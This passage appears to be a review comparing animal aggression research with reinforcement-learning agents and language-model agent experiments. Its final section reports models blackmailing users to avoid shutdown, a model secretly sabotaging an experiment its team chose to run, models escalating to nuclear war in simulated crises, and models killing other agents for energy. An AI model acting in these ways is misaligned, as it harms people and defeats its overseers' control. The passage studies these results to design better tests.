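Experimenters can also produce attacks by operating on the brain. *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* describes experiments from the 1920s in which cats hissed and struck with their paws without provocation after surgeons disconnected the forebrain but left the hypothalamus and the pathways below it intact. Cats with a cut behind the hypothalamus did not show this behavior. In later experiments, destroying the middle part of the hypothalamus made some animals less aggressive and others more so.

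Electrical stimulation gave clearer results in cats, rats, chickens and monkeys. *Sexual Dimorphism in Aggression* notes that rats stimulated in the "hypothalamic attack area" will attack males, females and even mice. In mice, researchers have narrowed the source to the ventrolateral part of the ventromedial hypothalamus (VMHvl). *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reports that silencing this region stops males from attacking each other, while activating it makes them attack females and inanimate objects.

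Attacks on objects look like the misdirected aggression that Lorenz predicted, but here the experimenter triggers them. Stimulation shows that the brain has a mechanism for attack, but not that aggression builds up on its own between fights. The stimulation might raise b, make the rival seem weaker, make a win seem more valuable, or set off the movements of attack without any valuation.

The poking task helps narrow this down because a male pokes before any rival is present. Stimulating the VMHvl between visits made males poke sooner and, in a separate test, do more work for an opponent. Suppressing the region made them poke less for an opponent but just as often for water. The VMHvl therefore affects the pursuit of a fight as well as the attack. Minakuchi, Guthman and colleagues (2022) similarly argued in *Independent inhibitory control mechanisms for aggressive motivation and action* that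 different inhibitory signals restrain the motivation to attack and the attack itself.

### A signal that outlasts the intruder

If aggression is a motivational state, something in the brain should maintain that state between attacks. Nair and colleagues looked for it in recordings from the VMHvl of male mice. Few individual neurons were active only during attacks, so the researchers fitted a mathematical model to the activity of the whole group. In the model, about a fifth of the neurons contributed to one slowly changing signal. This signal was low while a male sniffed an intruder, higher when he mounted it in a show of dominance, and highest when he attacked.

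The signal behaves like a leaky store. Without further input it decays as

a(t) = a(0)e^(−t/τ),

where τ, the time constant, sets how slowly it fades. Nair and colleagues estimated τ at over 100 seconds for this signal. At τ = 100, 74% of the activity would remain after 30 seconds. With a time constant of 5 seconds, less than 1% would remain. A slow signal can therefore carry a male's readiness to attack across the pauses in a fight.

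Nair and colleagues call this an approximate line attractor, meaning that the network can stay near any of a range of levels of activity and returns to roughly the same level after a disturbance. When they replaced one intruder with another 30 to 60 seconds later, activity jumped briefly and then returned almost to its previous level.

Among 14 mice, those with longer time constants spent more of their time attacking. The correlation was strong (r² = 0.77), but it doesn't establish the direction of causation. A persistent signal might make a male more aggressive, or repeated fighting might make the signal more persistent.

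In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024), Vinograd, Nair and colleagues tested whether the brain region itself maintains the signal. They held each mouse's head still under a microscope while it watched other males fight, which produces a similar signal. They then removed the fighting mice and used light to activate five of the neurons that contributed most to that signal. Each two-second burst of light added to the activity left by the previous one, until the activity levelled off after the third burst. When they activated five neurons linked to a faster signal, activity rose and fell back each time.

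This is strong evidence that neurons in the VMHvl can store a persistent signal. It is less certain whether the signal makes a mouse attack, because the restrained mice could not fight and showed no obvious change in behaviour. Mountoufaris, Nair and colleagues add causal evidence in *A line attractor encoding a persistent internal state requires neuropeptide signaling*. They used gene editing to disrupt receptors for neuropeptides, which are slow-acting chemical messengers, and found that the line attractor depends on them. Vinograd and colleagues say that aggression does too.

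None of this supports Lorenz's account of how the drive changes over time. In his account, energy builds up when no rival is around and drains away during a fight, whereas the signal in the VMHvl rises during an encounter and fades over tens of seconds once the intruder has gone. Similar signals also occur outside aggression. Nair and colleagues found one in mating males, carried mostly by different neurons in the same region, and Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, found one in mating females.

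The signal might be part of how a male decides whether to attack. Nair and colleagues suggest that it could measure the intensity of an aggressive state, accumulate evidence about the intruder until it reaches a level that triggers attack, or do both.

### Crickets that add up a rival's blows

Male crickets fight over females and burrows in a fixed sequence. They fence with their antennae, spread their jaws, lock them together and wrestle until one turns away. Stevenson and Rillich have studied what makes a cricket persist or flee. A male fights longer if he has recently won or if he occupies a burrow, and both effects depend on octopamine, an insect relative of noradrenaline. In their account, he adds up his opponent's aggressive acts during the fight and flees when the total passes a threshold. Nitric oxide, another chemical signal, helps cause the retreat and keeps the loser submissive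 for some hours.

Fighting in crickets is a conditional policy, and much of its mechanism is known. A male's wins are some evidence of his chances, his opponent's blows are evidence of the rival's strength, and a burrow raises the value of winning. Each kind of experience shifts the balance between fighting on and leaving, so he doesn't need to calculate x or V.

A biologist could fairly describe high octopamine as a strong motivation to fight. So although the cricket evidence fits poorly with a drive that works independently of circumstances, it doesn't show that crickets lack a drive in the weaker sense of b. Testing for that would take an experiment like the mouse one, in which a cricket could choose whether to meet a rival he was sure to beat when there was nothing to win.

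### How a motivation can carry out a conditional rule

John McNamara and Alasdair Houston argued in 2009 that biologists should study the function of a behaviour together with the mechanism that produces it. Selection acts on mechanisms, and a fairly simple one may do well on average across the conditions a species usually encounters. A motivational state that rises and falls at the right times could be such a mechanism.

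Suppose that a male has a readiness to fight, m, which normally sits at 0.8, and that he fights only when m is above 0.75. After each fight, the new value is

0.8m + 0.2 after a win, and 0.8m after a loss.

Between fights, m moves halfway back to 0.8 every hour. When a male loses, his m drops from 0.8 to 0.64 and he avoids fights. His m is 0.72 after one hour and 0.76 after two, so he is ready to fight again. A male that usually loses will spend much of his time below the threshold, while one that usually wins will stay above it. The rule therefore makes weak males fight less often than strong ones without any male measuring his own strength.

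After a fight, each male's readiness to fight returns towards 0.8. The loser's rises, while the winner's falls from 0.84 just after his win to 0.82 an hour later. Lorenz's theory predicts that both males become readier to fight as time passes, and that neither stops at 0.8. Someone who watched only the loser might conclude that aggressive energy was building up, because his readiness rises with time since his last fight. The crickets' aggression recovers within hours and then levels off, which is more like the males in this example than like Lorenz's prediction.

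### When a simple mechanism misfires

A mechanism that works well on average can work badly in a setting the species rarely encounters. Tim Fawcett, Steven Hamblin and Luc-Alain Giraldeau made this point in 2013 when they criticised what they called the "behavioral gambit", the assumption that an animal's psychological mechanisms will not stop it from behaving optimally in each situation.

If an experimenter gives the male in the example five weak opponents in quick succession, his readiness climbs from 0.8 to 0.93. He then attacks even an opponent as strong as he is, although with V = 2 and C = 6 such a fight loses him 2 on average. He won the five fights because the experimenter chose weak opponents, whereas in the wild five wins in a row would usually mean that he was stronger than most of his neighbours.

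Crickets may provide a real case of a response that is sensible in the wild but can misfire in the laboratory. Hofmann and Stevenson reported in 2000 that defeated males soon fought again if the researchers first made them fly. Flying doesn't make a cricket stronger than the male that beat him, but in nature a male that has flown has probably left that rival behind, so his earlier defeat is a weaker guide to his chances. In the laboratory, he can end up fighting the same winner again.

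The mice that poke for an opponent may be misfiring in a similar way. A wild male that beats a weaker rival may keep him away from food and females, so a brain that treats winning as a reward would usually lead him to useful fights. In the experiment, winning is still rewarding but no longer brings those benefits. This explanation is plausible but untested. Laboratory strains have also bred in captivity for many generations, which could have changed how rewarding they find fighting. Running the same task with descendants of wild mice would show whether they also work for fights that bring no other benefit.

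Because a rule can misfire, biologists are also limited in what they can conclude from a fight that brings no benefit. A male that attacks when V is 0 may have a lasting appetite for fighting, or he may be following a rule that treats an unfamiliar situation as a familiar one. Repeated experience could help distinguish these explanations. A male that has merely learned to expect food or a female after a win should lose interest once wins stop bringing them, while a male with an inherited reward for fighting should carry on. The mice poked to gain access to opponents over days of training with no other reward, which favours an inherited reward, at least in the males that learned the task.

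## Agents trained by reinforcement learning to compete for resources

Biologists have to infer from a mouse's behaviour whether it finds fighting rewarding, but the programmer of an artificial agent chooses its rewards and can give none for fighting itself. If the agent still learns to fight, competition for resources is enough to produce the behaviour.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards. It becomes more likely to repeat an action in similar situations if the reward was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) uses two versions. In action-value learning, the agent estimates the reward from each action separately and tends to choose the action with the higher estimate. In actor-critic learning, it keeps a preference between the actions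 and a single estimate of its overall reward, and updates both according to the difference between the actual and expected reward.

### Learning when to fight

Suppose an agent can observe its chance of beating a rival that is certain to fight. As in the earlier contests, the reward is 2 for a win, −6 for a loss and 0 for retreating. The average reward for fighting is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.2 when the chance of winning is 0.9, and −2 when it is 0.5.

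An actor-critic agent might begin with a preference θ of 0 in each situation and fight with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5. A typical update after a fight is

new θ = θ + 0.1 × (reward − expected reward) × (1 − probability of fighting).

If the agent expects 0 at first, a win raises θ to 0.1 and the probability of fighting to 0.52, while a loss lowers them to −0.3 and 0.43. On average, θ rises by 0.06 when the chance of winning is 0.9 and falls by 0.1 when it is 0.5. With enough training, the agent almost always fights at 0.9 and almost always retreats at 0.5. It learns this without being rewarded for fighting itself and without calculating C/(V + C).

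Retreating also becomes less likely at 0.9, although it carries no penalty, because its reward of 0 is lower than the reward of about 1 that the agent has learned to expect in that situation.

Bad luck can stop an agent from learning the better action. An action-value agent that always chose the action with the higher estimate would stop fighting if it lost its first fight, which happens one time in ten when its chance of winning is 0.9. It would then always retreat, so it would never learn that fighting usually brings more reward than retreating. Programmers therefore usually make agents try the action with the lower estimate from time to time.

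### Fighting to find out who is stronger

The average of −2 for an even fight doesn't include the effects of later meetings between the same two animals. Grewal, Hall and colleagues (2018) point out in *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* that an animal that wrongly accepts a subordinate position loses many resources rather than one. An animal can therefore benefit from accepting heavy losses early on to find out which of the two is stronger.

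Suppose one fight settles who gives way in the next n meetings, each worth 2 to the winner. An animal with an even chance of winning averages −2 from the fight and n from the later meetings. If retreating now would mean retreating every time, fighting is better when n is greater than 2. An agent trained to maximise its total reward over many meetings may therefore learn to fight at even odds in the first meeting.

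Hall, Porter and Dawkins (2019), in *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game*, simulated pairs of animals that met 1,000 times. Their animals revise a belief about their chance of beating a particular opponent, rather than strengthening actions that have paid well. After m wins and n losses, the average of this belief is

(α + m)/(α + β + m + n),

where α and β describe what the animal believed at the start. With both set to 1, the estimate starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.33 after one loss. With α at 5, the animal behaves as if it had already won four fights, and the estimate starts at 0.83.

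In the simulations with the largest penalty for losing, one kind of learner attacks while its estimated chance of winning is at least 0.5 and otherwise retreats. With α at 1, it gives up if it loses the first fight, and it then learns nothing more because it no longer fights. With α at 5, it gives up only after five straight losses. An animal whose true chance of winning is 0.8 would lose the first fight one time in five, but five in a row only about once in 3,000 times. A higher α therefore protects strong animals from giving up too early, but it makes weak ones endure more defeats. The least aggressive learners of this kind did worse than most other learners, and the most aggressive also did poorly when the penalty for losing was very large.

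The most successful learners fought for a limited time and then settled into a stable relationship without fights. Evenly matched animals took longer to settle. However, learners could not invade a population that used "Grim", a simple strategy of sharing the resource until the opponent attacks and then attacking in every later round. They failed because a learner's first exploratory attack permanently ended the sharing.

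### Dominance among simulated animals

Real animals may not update their beliefs as exactly as the animals in the iterated game do. Leimar and McNamara (2023) argue in *Game theory in biology* that social life is often too complex for such calculations, and that models should use simpler mechanisms from psychology and neuroscience, such as reinforcement learning.

In a model Olof Leimar published in 2021, animals in a group meet in pairs, and each acts aggressively or submissively. They learn during their lives by the actor-critic method, a form of reinforcement learning, while selection over generations adjusts inherited traits such as how fast they learn. Higher-ranked animals have more offspring.

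Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, extended the model by making fights reduce an animal's strength and its chance of survival. They simulated 2,000 groups of eight contestants over many thousands of generations. An animal's preference for acting aggressively towards an opponent is

f × G + (1 − f) × O + γ × observed difference in ability.

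G is what the animal has learned from all its opponents, and O is what it has learned from this particular opponent. The inherited trait f sets how far it generalises from one opponent to another, and γ sets how strongly it responds to what it observes.

The animals reproduce at the end of the season, too late for reproduction to reward each act. Instead, they inherit a perceived reward for acting aggressively, and they perceive a penalty whenever both contestants are aggressive. Apart from random variation, the penalty is e^(rival's ability − own ability), which is 1 against an equal, 1.65 against a rival 0.5 units stronger and 0.61 against one 0.5 units weaker. An animal with a perceived reward of 1 would therefore find fights with weaker rivals rewarding and fights with stronger ones punishing.

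The perceived reward resembles the fighting bonus in the previous section, but here selection sets its size and it stands in for later reproduction. The simulated animals have a drive in the weak sense and also follow a conditional policy. Because the model includes this reward, it doesn't show that dominance can emerge without a reward for aggression.

Most pairs settled their dominance relationship in the first contest, and stronger animals usually ranked higher. How much lower-ranked animals fought depended on what they could gain without winning. When 80% of reproduction was independent of rank and the other 20% went to the top animal, the lowest-ranked animals fought less than the top one. Leimar and Bshary call this "opting out" and mention alternative mating tactics as one way for low-ranked males to reproduce.

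When Leimar and Bshary removed every cost of fighting, the animals kept fighting and no hierarchy formed. The simple contest rule gives a similar result, because when the cost of fighting (C) is 0, an animal should fight whenever it has any chance of winning.

### When rivals learn too

An agent's behaviour can change what its rivals learn. McNamara and colleagues illustrate this with five players who repeatedly choose between two actions. A player's payoff is the number of others who choose the opposite action. If all five choose at random with equal probability, each averages 2. If one player always takes the second action while the other four learn, the learners shift towards the first until both actions give them the same average payoff, which happens when they choose the second a third of the time. The player with the fixed action then averages 4 × 2/3, or about 2.67.

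The same can happen in fights. If one agent always attacks, an evenly matched rival should learn to retreat, and the attacker then gets 2 each time. Someone who saw only the early fights might conclude that the attacker had a drive to fight, because it kept fighting at an average loss. A researcher could check this by pairing the attacker with rivals that cannot learn. Persistence would then bring no later benefit, so an agent that was still learning should stop attacking rivals that always fight back.

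Evolution can also alter how a learner values the outcomes of a contest. In one version of the hawk-dove game, McNamara and colleagues let the perceived value of the resource and the perceived cost of defeat shift in opposite directions. An animal that perceived a resource value of 2 as 2.44 and a cost of 6 as 4.91 would fight when its chance of winning exceeded 0.67 instead of 0.75. Unlike a fighting bonus, this bias gives an animal no reason to fight when there is no resource to win.

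In another simulation, fighting ability could evolve, and poor fighters had a compensating advantage outside contests. A distinct group of very poor fighters appeared, and they quickly learned not to play hawk. Learning might thus help a population divide into fighters and non-fighters. McNamara and colleagues suggest that contests over dominance could be a starting point for the evolution of different mating types, but their model does not include mating tactics.

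### Apples and chicken coops

In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind found that agents could learn to attack rivals even though they received rewards only for gathering food. In their game, two agents moved around a grid, and each earned a point for every apple it gathered. An agent could also fire a beam, which removed its rival from the game for a while after two hits. Firing brought no points and used time that the agent could have spent gathering. The agents rarely attacked when apples were plentiful and attacked more often when apples were scarce.

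Suppose an agent can gather at most four apples while its rival is away. If ten apples grow in that time, the agent gains nothing by removing the rival. If only four grow, it gets all four instead of an equal share of two. The attack is worthwhile if the agent forgoes fewer than two apples by spending time on it.

The apple game has no injuries, so it provides little evidence about how agents learn to avoid strong rivals. It also has only two players. In 2024, Reuth Mirsky and co-authors studied larger groups in an environment called Chicken Coop. Populations of agents invented and enforced a dominance hierarchy, and passed it on to new populations. The programmers neither specified the hierarchy nor added an internal reward for dominance. Leimar's model is weaker evidence that dominance can emerge from competition alone, because its animals could inherit a reward for aggression.

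### Situations missing from training

An agent that has only ever been weak may always retreat. This behaviour doesn't show whether the agent would retreat at any strength or would fight once it had a good chance of winning. Both policies would have earned the same reward in training, so the reward cannot have favoured one over the other.

Suppose an agent trains only against rivals it beats 20% or 40% of the time. If a win is worth 2 and a loss −6, a fight brings an average of −4.4 against the 20% rivals and −2.8 against the 40% rivals, so the agent should retreat from both. Its behavior against a rival it would beat 90% of the time depends on how it represents what it has learned.

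| How the agent learns | At 0.2 and 0.4 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Fits a straight line relating the value of fighting to the chance of winning | Retreats | Fights |
| Learns one average value for all fights | Retreats | Retreats |
| Adjusts a direct preference for fighting, a + b × chance of winning, starting with a and b at 0 | Retreats | Retreats, even more reliably |

The line in the first row passes through both training values and gives 1.2 at a 0.9 chance of winning, which is correct even though the agent has never been in that situation. In the third row, fighting always did worse than retreating, so every average update lowers both a and b, and the preference for fighting becomes more negative as the chance of winning rises. After one average update for each kind of rival, with a learning rate of 1, the agent would fight with probability 0.13 when its chance of winning is 0.2 and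 with probability 0.10 when it is 0.9.

The two learners behave differently when strong because they extended the same experience differently, not because either has a hidden desire to fight or to avoid fighting. A neural network has many more adjustable numbers than these examples, and its behaviour when strong can also depend on its starting values and on other tasks it has learned. The surest way to find out how trained agents behave when strong is to put them in strong positions, with learning switched off, and watch what they do. Researchers should repeat the test with several agents trained from different random starting points. If an agent needs to behave well when strong, its training should include strong positions.

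Leimar and Bshary ran a similar test on their simulated animals. After a season in a group, each survivor met an inexperienced opponent of exactly equal ability. The survivors had recovered from their injuries but remembered what they had learned. Those that had ranked high tended to win and those that had ranked low to lose.

The trait f determines how strongly past defeats affect an animal's behavior toward a new opponent. Suppose an animal's general experience has left G at −3, it has learned nothing yet about the new opponent, and the two look equally strong. It acts aggressively with probability 0.43 if f is 0.1, and 0.29 if f is 0.3. Selection tuned f in the simulated animals over many generations, whereas a network trained only while weak has had no such selection on how it behaves when strong.

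### When the prize disappears

A learned tendency to fight can outlast its payoff. Consider an action-value agent that has learned that fighting is worth 1.2 when it has a 0.9 chance of winning. If a researcher removes the prize but keeps the risk of injury, a fight now brings −0.6 on average. Suppose that each fight moves the agent's estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. After n fights, the estimate will on average be

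−0.6 + 1.8 × 0.9ⁿ.

This falls below 0 after 11 fights. Until then the agent has reason to continue, based on an estimate that is out of date.

If the fights also become harmless, the tendency to fight can last much longer. Fighting and retreating now both give a reward of 0, so an actor-critic agent's updates no longer shift its preference toward either one on average. The agent may keep fighting indefinitely, even though fighting has never been rewarding in itself.

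Learned retreat can be even harder to correct. Suppose an agent has learned to avoid evenly matched fights because they have an average payoff of −2, and a researcher then removes the risk of injury. These fights are now worth 1, but an agent that never fights cannot discover this. The agent may therefore stay peaceful because of a danger that no longer exists, and its behaviour could change quickly if it happened to try a fight.

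When learning is off, rewards can't change the policy, so the agent stops fighting when the prize is removed only if its policy already takes account of whether there is a prize. If every training contest had a prize of 2, the agent had no need to learn this. In a good test, researchers therefore first remove the prize visibly with learning off, then turn learning back on while fights still carry a penalty. The table gives the expected results for three agents that fight a rival they beat 90% of the time.

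| What the agent learned | Prize removed, learning off | Prize removed, learning on |
|---|---|---|
| To fight this rival only for a prize | Stops at once | Does not resume |
| To fight this rival whether or not there is a prize | Continues | Stops after some fights |
| To fight for the prize and for a bonus of 1 per fight, which remains in place | Continues | Continues |

The third agent keeps fighting because the bonus exceeds the average loss of 0.6. If the programmer also removed the bonus, its fighting should fade. With learning turned off, the second and third agents behave alike, so a researcher who saw only that stage could mistake a habit for behavior sustained by a lasting reward.

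Fights must still carry a penalty in the second stage, because a habit may not fade if fighting and retreating earn the same reward. Researchers should also keep the rival's strength constant while they change the prize, and then vary the rival's strength separately. Otherwise they could not tell which change the agent had responded to.

Researchers could also let the agent choose between a route to an easily beaten rival and an empty route, with no resource on either. This resembles the task in which mice poked their noses into a hole to get access to an opponent. As with the mice, researchers would need many trials, because the agent might at first choose a route that had once led to a resource.

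In the apple game, an agent could collect more apples when its rival was absent, so after training it may value that absence for a while even when there are no apples left. Researchers could test this by running trained agents in one world with no apples and another with more apples than both agents could gather. Attacking gains nothing in either world. An agent that attacked only in the world with apples might be responding to the sight of them, regardless of their number. If it attacked in both worlds and stopped after further training, it had probably learned a habit.

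## Language-model agents and conditional aggression

The agents in the apple game learned to attack by playing it, whereas a language-model agent usually enters a test with its behaviour already learned, mostly from human writing. It reads a description of its situation, called a prompt, and replies with text that a program turns into an action. Researchers normally leave the model unchanged during an experiment, so they can change the prompt and see whether harmful actions become more or less common.

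### Machines without an evolved wish to dominate

One reason to expect little aggression from language-model agents is that they did not evolve. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American article by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that AI never developed the survival instinct that gives animals an impulse to dominate. The article also separates dominance from intelligence, using Asian elephants as an example. Females are highly intelligent but live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight because only the strongest can mate.

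The elephants are good evidence that intelligence doesn't require dominance. They provide little evidence that fighting requires a drive, because male elephants fight where winning brings matings, as we would expect if they followed a conditional policy. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply to a later statement by LeCun, similarly objects that dominant behaviour in animals is often a means to mates or food.

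The contest rule from the earlier sections suggests that LeCun's argument is only partly right. Only an agent with an internal reward for fighting has a reason to fight when there is nothing to win, so the absence of this drive removes one cause of aggression. But an agent without the drive still does best to fight when there is a prize and its chance of winning is high enough. It could learn this from rewards or work it out from a description of the contest.

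The same agent stays peaceful when its chances of winning are too low. People who control its surroundings can also prevent fights by making them unprofitable, which would be harder with an agent that enjoyed fighting.

### Attacks in a world without food

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents in a grid world where every step used energy and agents died when they ran out. Agents could look for food, share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt described these options but included no instruction to survive.

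In the harshest test, two agents each started with 20 units of energy, side by side and with no food. Staying still used 1 unit per step, so an agent that killed its neighbour at once could last about 40 steps instead of 20. Masumori and Ikegami repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." In a separate test, they told single agents to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of deadly poison.

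| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Went for the treasure despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

Masumori and Ikegami do not report the number of trials, but these percentages fit six per model and prompt. If there were only six, the zeros are weak evidence that those models are peaceful, because a model that attacked 39% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making no attacks in six trials. GPT-4o's fall from five attacks to one may also be due to chance, since a difference at least that large would occur about 8% of the time if the added sentence had no effect.

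The test can't show that scarcity caused the attacks, because it had no matching condition with plenty of food. In a larger simulation with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared energy often and attacked only occasionally. This is consistent with scarcity causing the attacks, but the two simulations also differed in the number of agents, the length of the run and the opportunity to reproduce.

The attacks do not follow the game's payoffs closely either. The prompt mentioned no risk to an attacker, so an agent maximising only its own energy should have attacked any neighbour that had energy, but five of the eight models never attacked. Something other than the payoffs must have restrained them, perhaps training against harming others.

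In Masumori and Ikegami's trials, readiness to attack and reluctance to enter poison did not go together. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but always went for the treasure despite the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison, but when there was no food it shared its energy in 83% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami concluded that some models have genuine survival instincts, but a single instinct of this kind should strengthen both tendencies.

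### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. In each of 21 games, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored these actions on an escalation scale that the models did not see. Tactical nuclear strikes began at 450, and full nuclear war was 1,000.

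Nine games had no stated deadline and 12 had one. GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between the two conditions. Without a deadline, its highest action in a game had a median score of 175, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, the median was 900, and it won six of eight games. It twice reached full nuclear war, but both times the simulation's random accidents had raised its action above the level it chose.

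A deadline can make fighting worthwhile for a losing side because holding back then means certain defeat. In the earlier contest rule, retreating costs nothing. If retreating instead costs L, an agent should fight when its chance of winning satisfies

x > (C − L)/(V + C).

With V = 2, C = 6 and L = 4, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.25. An internal reward of 4 for fighting would lower it by the same amount. A researcher can tell the two apart by removing the threat of defeat, because only the agent with the internal reward should then keep fighting at poor odds. GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline is therefore evidence against a constant drive to escalate.

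Claude's highest action had a median of about 850 with or without a deadline, and Claude won all six of its games against other models when there was no deadline. The rules rewarded escalation by giving territory to whichever side chose the more extreme action, so Claude's escalation isn't necessarily evidence of a drive. The rules may also help explain why no model ever made a concession.

Payne's design leaves the effect of the deadline uncertain because only some stories had one, such as those involving a threat to a regime's survival or fear of a first strike. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. Playing each story with and without a deadline would separate them.

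GPT-5.2 also seems to have responded to only some circumstances. In a scenario about an alliance's credibility, with no deadline, it never escalated above 250, even when Claude reached 575. An animal that follows a conditional rule usually responds to its rival, but GPT-5.2 kept holding back as it lost ground. Payne suggests that training on human feedback had given it a high threshold for escalation, but he could not examine the training.

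Newer models also respond to how a crisis is presented. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports a simulation of a dispute over Greenland, run with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion. Emphasising law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation. This is evidence of conditional behaviour, but changing the emphasis of a prompt doesn't necessarily change what a model stands to gain.

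### Weighing a goal against a harm

Other experiments give a model a goal that it can protect only by doing something harmful. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) varied the goal and the harm separately in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They tested one older model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 252 combinations of 14 goals and 18 harms.

Jaipersaud and Creager first asked the model which of two goals would be worse to lose and which of two harms was more severe. They used many such comparisons to score each goal and each harm. The model favoured the harmful action more when the goal was more important, and favoured refusal more when the harm was more severe. Together, the scores explained 56% of the variation in goal-harm combinations held back for testing, compared with 23% for goals alone and 30% for harms alone.

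This is the best-controlled evidence here that a language model's harmful choices depend on the stakes. But the harm is only loosely comparable to the injury a male beetle avoids by not fighting, because it falls on others. The model often avoided harming them even when this set back its own goal.

The rate of harm also depended on the form of the test. Jaipersaud and Creager placed some of the choices in simulated mailboxes. When the prompt stated that only the harmful action would protect the goal, the model took that action in 45% of runs. The rate fell to 25% when the model had to infer this from open messages, and to 3% when it also had to find the messages. But in this last version, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused in 84% of runs. In the remaining runs, it took the harmful action roughly one time in six. A low rate of harm can therefore reflect failure to finish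 the task, and a more capable model might do more harm because it finishes more often.

The best-known tests of this kind are experiments from 2025 on "agentic misalignment". *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) recounts that models in some of these experiments blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. A threat of replacement can put both the model's continued operation and its assigned goal at risk. Researchers can separate these two risks by replacing the model with a successor that has the same goal, or by keeping the model running and changing its goal. A model that acts only to advance its goal should accept the successor but resist the change of goal.

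The 2026 follow-up tested newer models in new scenarios. In one, a model working as a research agent objected to an experiment that its team had decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in one of 20. Ten other models did so in none of their 200 runs, though many interfered openly and told the team.

In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that if it cancelled the job openly, colleagues would probably restart it. It then made a hidden change instead. Choosing stealth where open resistance would fail resembles the behaviour of a sneaker. But this is only one transcript, and a model's written reasoning may not describe what produced its action.

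### Role-play and recognised tests

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach language to apes. It argues that many of the scheming results come from contrived stories, in which researchers ask a model to play an assistant with a goal, set that goal against another, and make the unethical option useful. The paper also says that the field has no clear theory of what would count as evidence. Simon Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something "visceral" to describe to policymakers. That purpose is a reason not to treat the scenarios as typical, though it doesn't make the results false.

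Payne's prompts, for example, described one leader as cautious and the other as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. In one game, Claude cited the instruction that "this opportunity may not come again" as a reason to press its advantage. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and that the differences between models persisted. This is a fair defence of comparing the models, but it does not show how any of them would behave without an assigned character.

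If role-play alone explained the harm, making a situation more obviously fictional might be expected to increase it. Two of the experiments found the opposite, at least for some models. GPT-4o attacked less once the prompt mentioned a game. Jaipersaud and Creager compared bare descriptions of a choice with the same choice inside a fictional story, using a score that converts to a probability in the same way as the preference θ in the previous section. On average,

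score in the story = 1.10 × score without it − 7.53.

A choice with a score of 5 would lead to harm 99% of the time without the story and 12% of the time with it.

A model that recognises a test might also behave better than it otherwise would. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs. It secretly interfered in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show whether recognising a test changed its behaviour. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

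Even a policy that a model follows as part of a role matters if people give the model a similar role in real use. The main uncertainty is how far results from one scenario apply to another. Lynch and colleagues caution that they deliberately searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted them to particular models, so their failure rates do not estimate those in ordinary use.

### Peaceful policies and retraining

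Language-model agents can also cooperate where simple theory predicts competition. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents shared a network in one game and chose how much of a product to sell in another. They tended to cooperate when the prompt described several rounds and a situation in which one side's gain was not simply the other's loss. Cooperation can still harm outsiders, because sellers that cooperate by producing less can charge their customers more.

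Agents can also reach a peaceful outcome after a hostile start. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a simulation in which agents with conflicting tasks disabled one another's programs. Newer models such as Mythos learned to negotiate a settlement in 98% of cases, but their first response was still to attack. A test that recorded only the final outcome would miss those attacks.

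Training can change a policy even when the payoffs stay the same. The Jerusalem Post reports that Anthropic responded to the blackmail results by changing its training methods and adding material that explains the principles behind good behaviour. Lynch and colleagues say that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but that their own new scenarios still produced other kinds of harm. Improvement on a known test may therefore not extend to every situation with similar stakes.

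### What a test should vary

A single scenario shows how an agent behaves in only one set of circumstances. To find out whether its aggression is conditional, researchers need to change one circumstance at a time and keep the rest of the prompt the same.

| What to vary | Possible change | Prediction if aggression depends on payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Relative power | The agent's chance of winning is 20%, 50% or 90% | More attacks on weaker rivals |
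| Scarcity | Food regrows slowly or quickly | More attacks when food is short |
| Threat | The same crisis has a deadline or none | More attacks when holding back means certain defeat |
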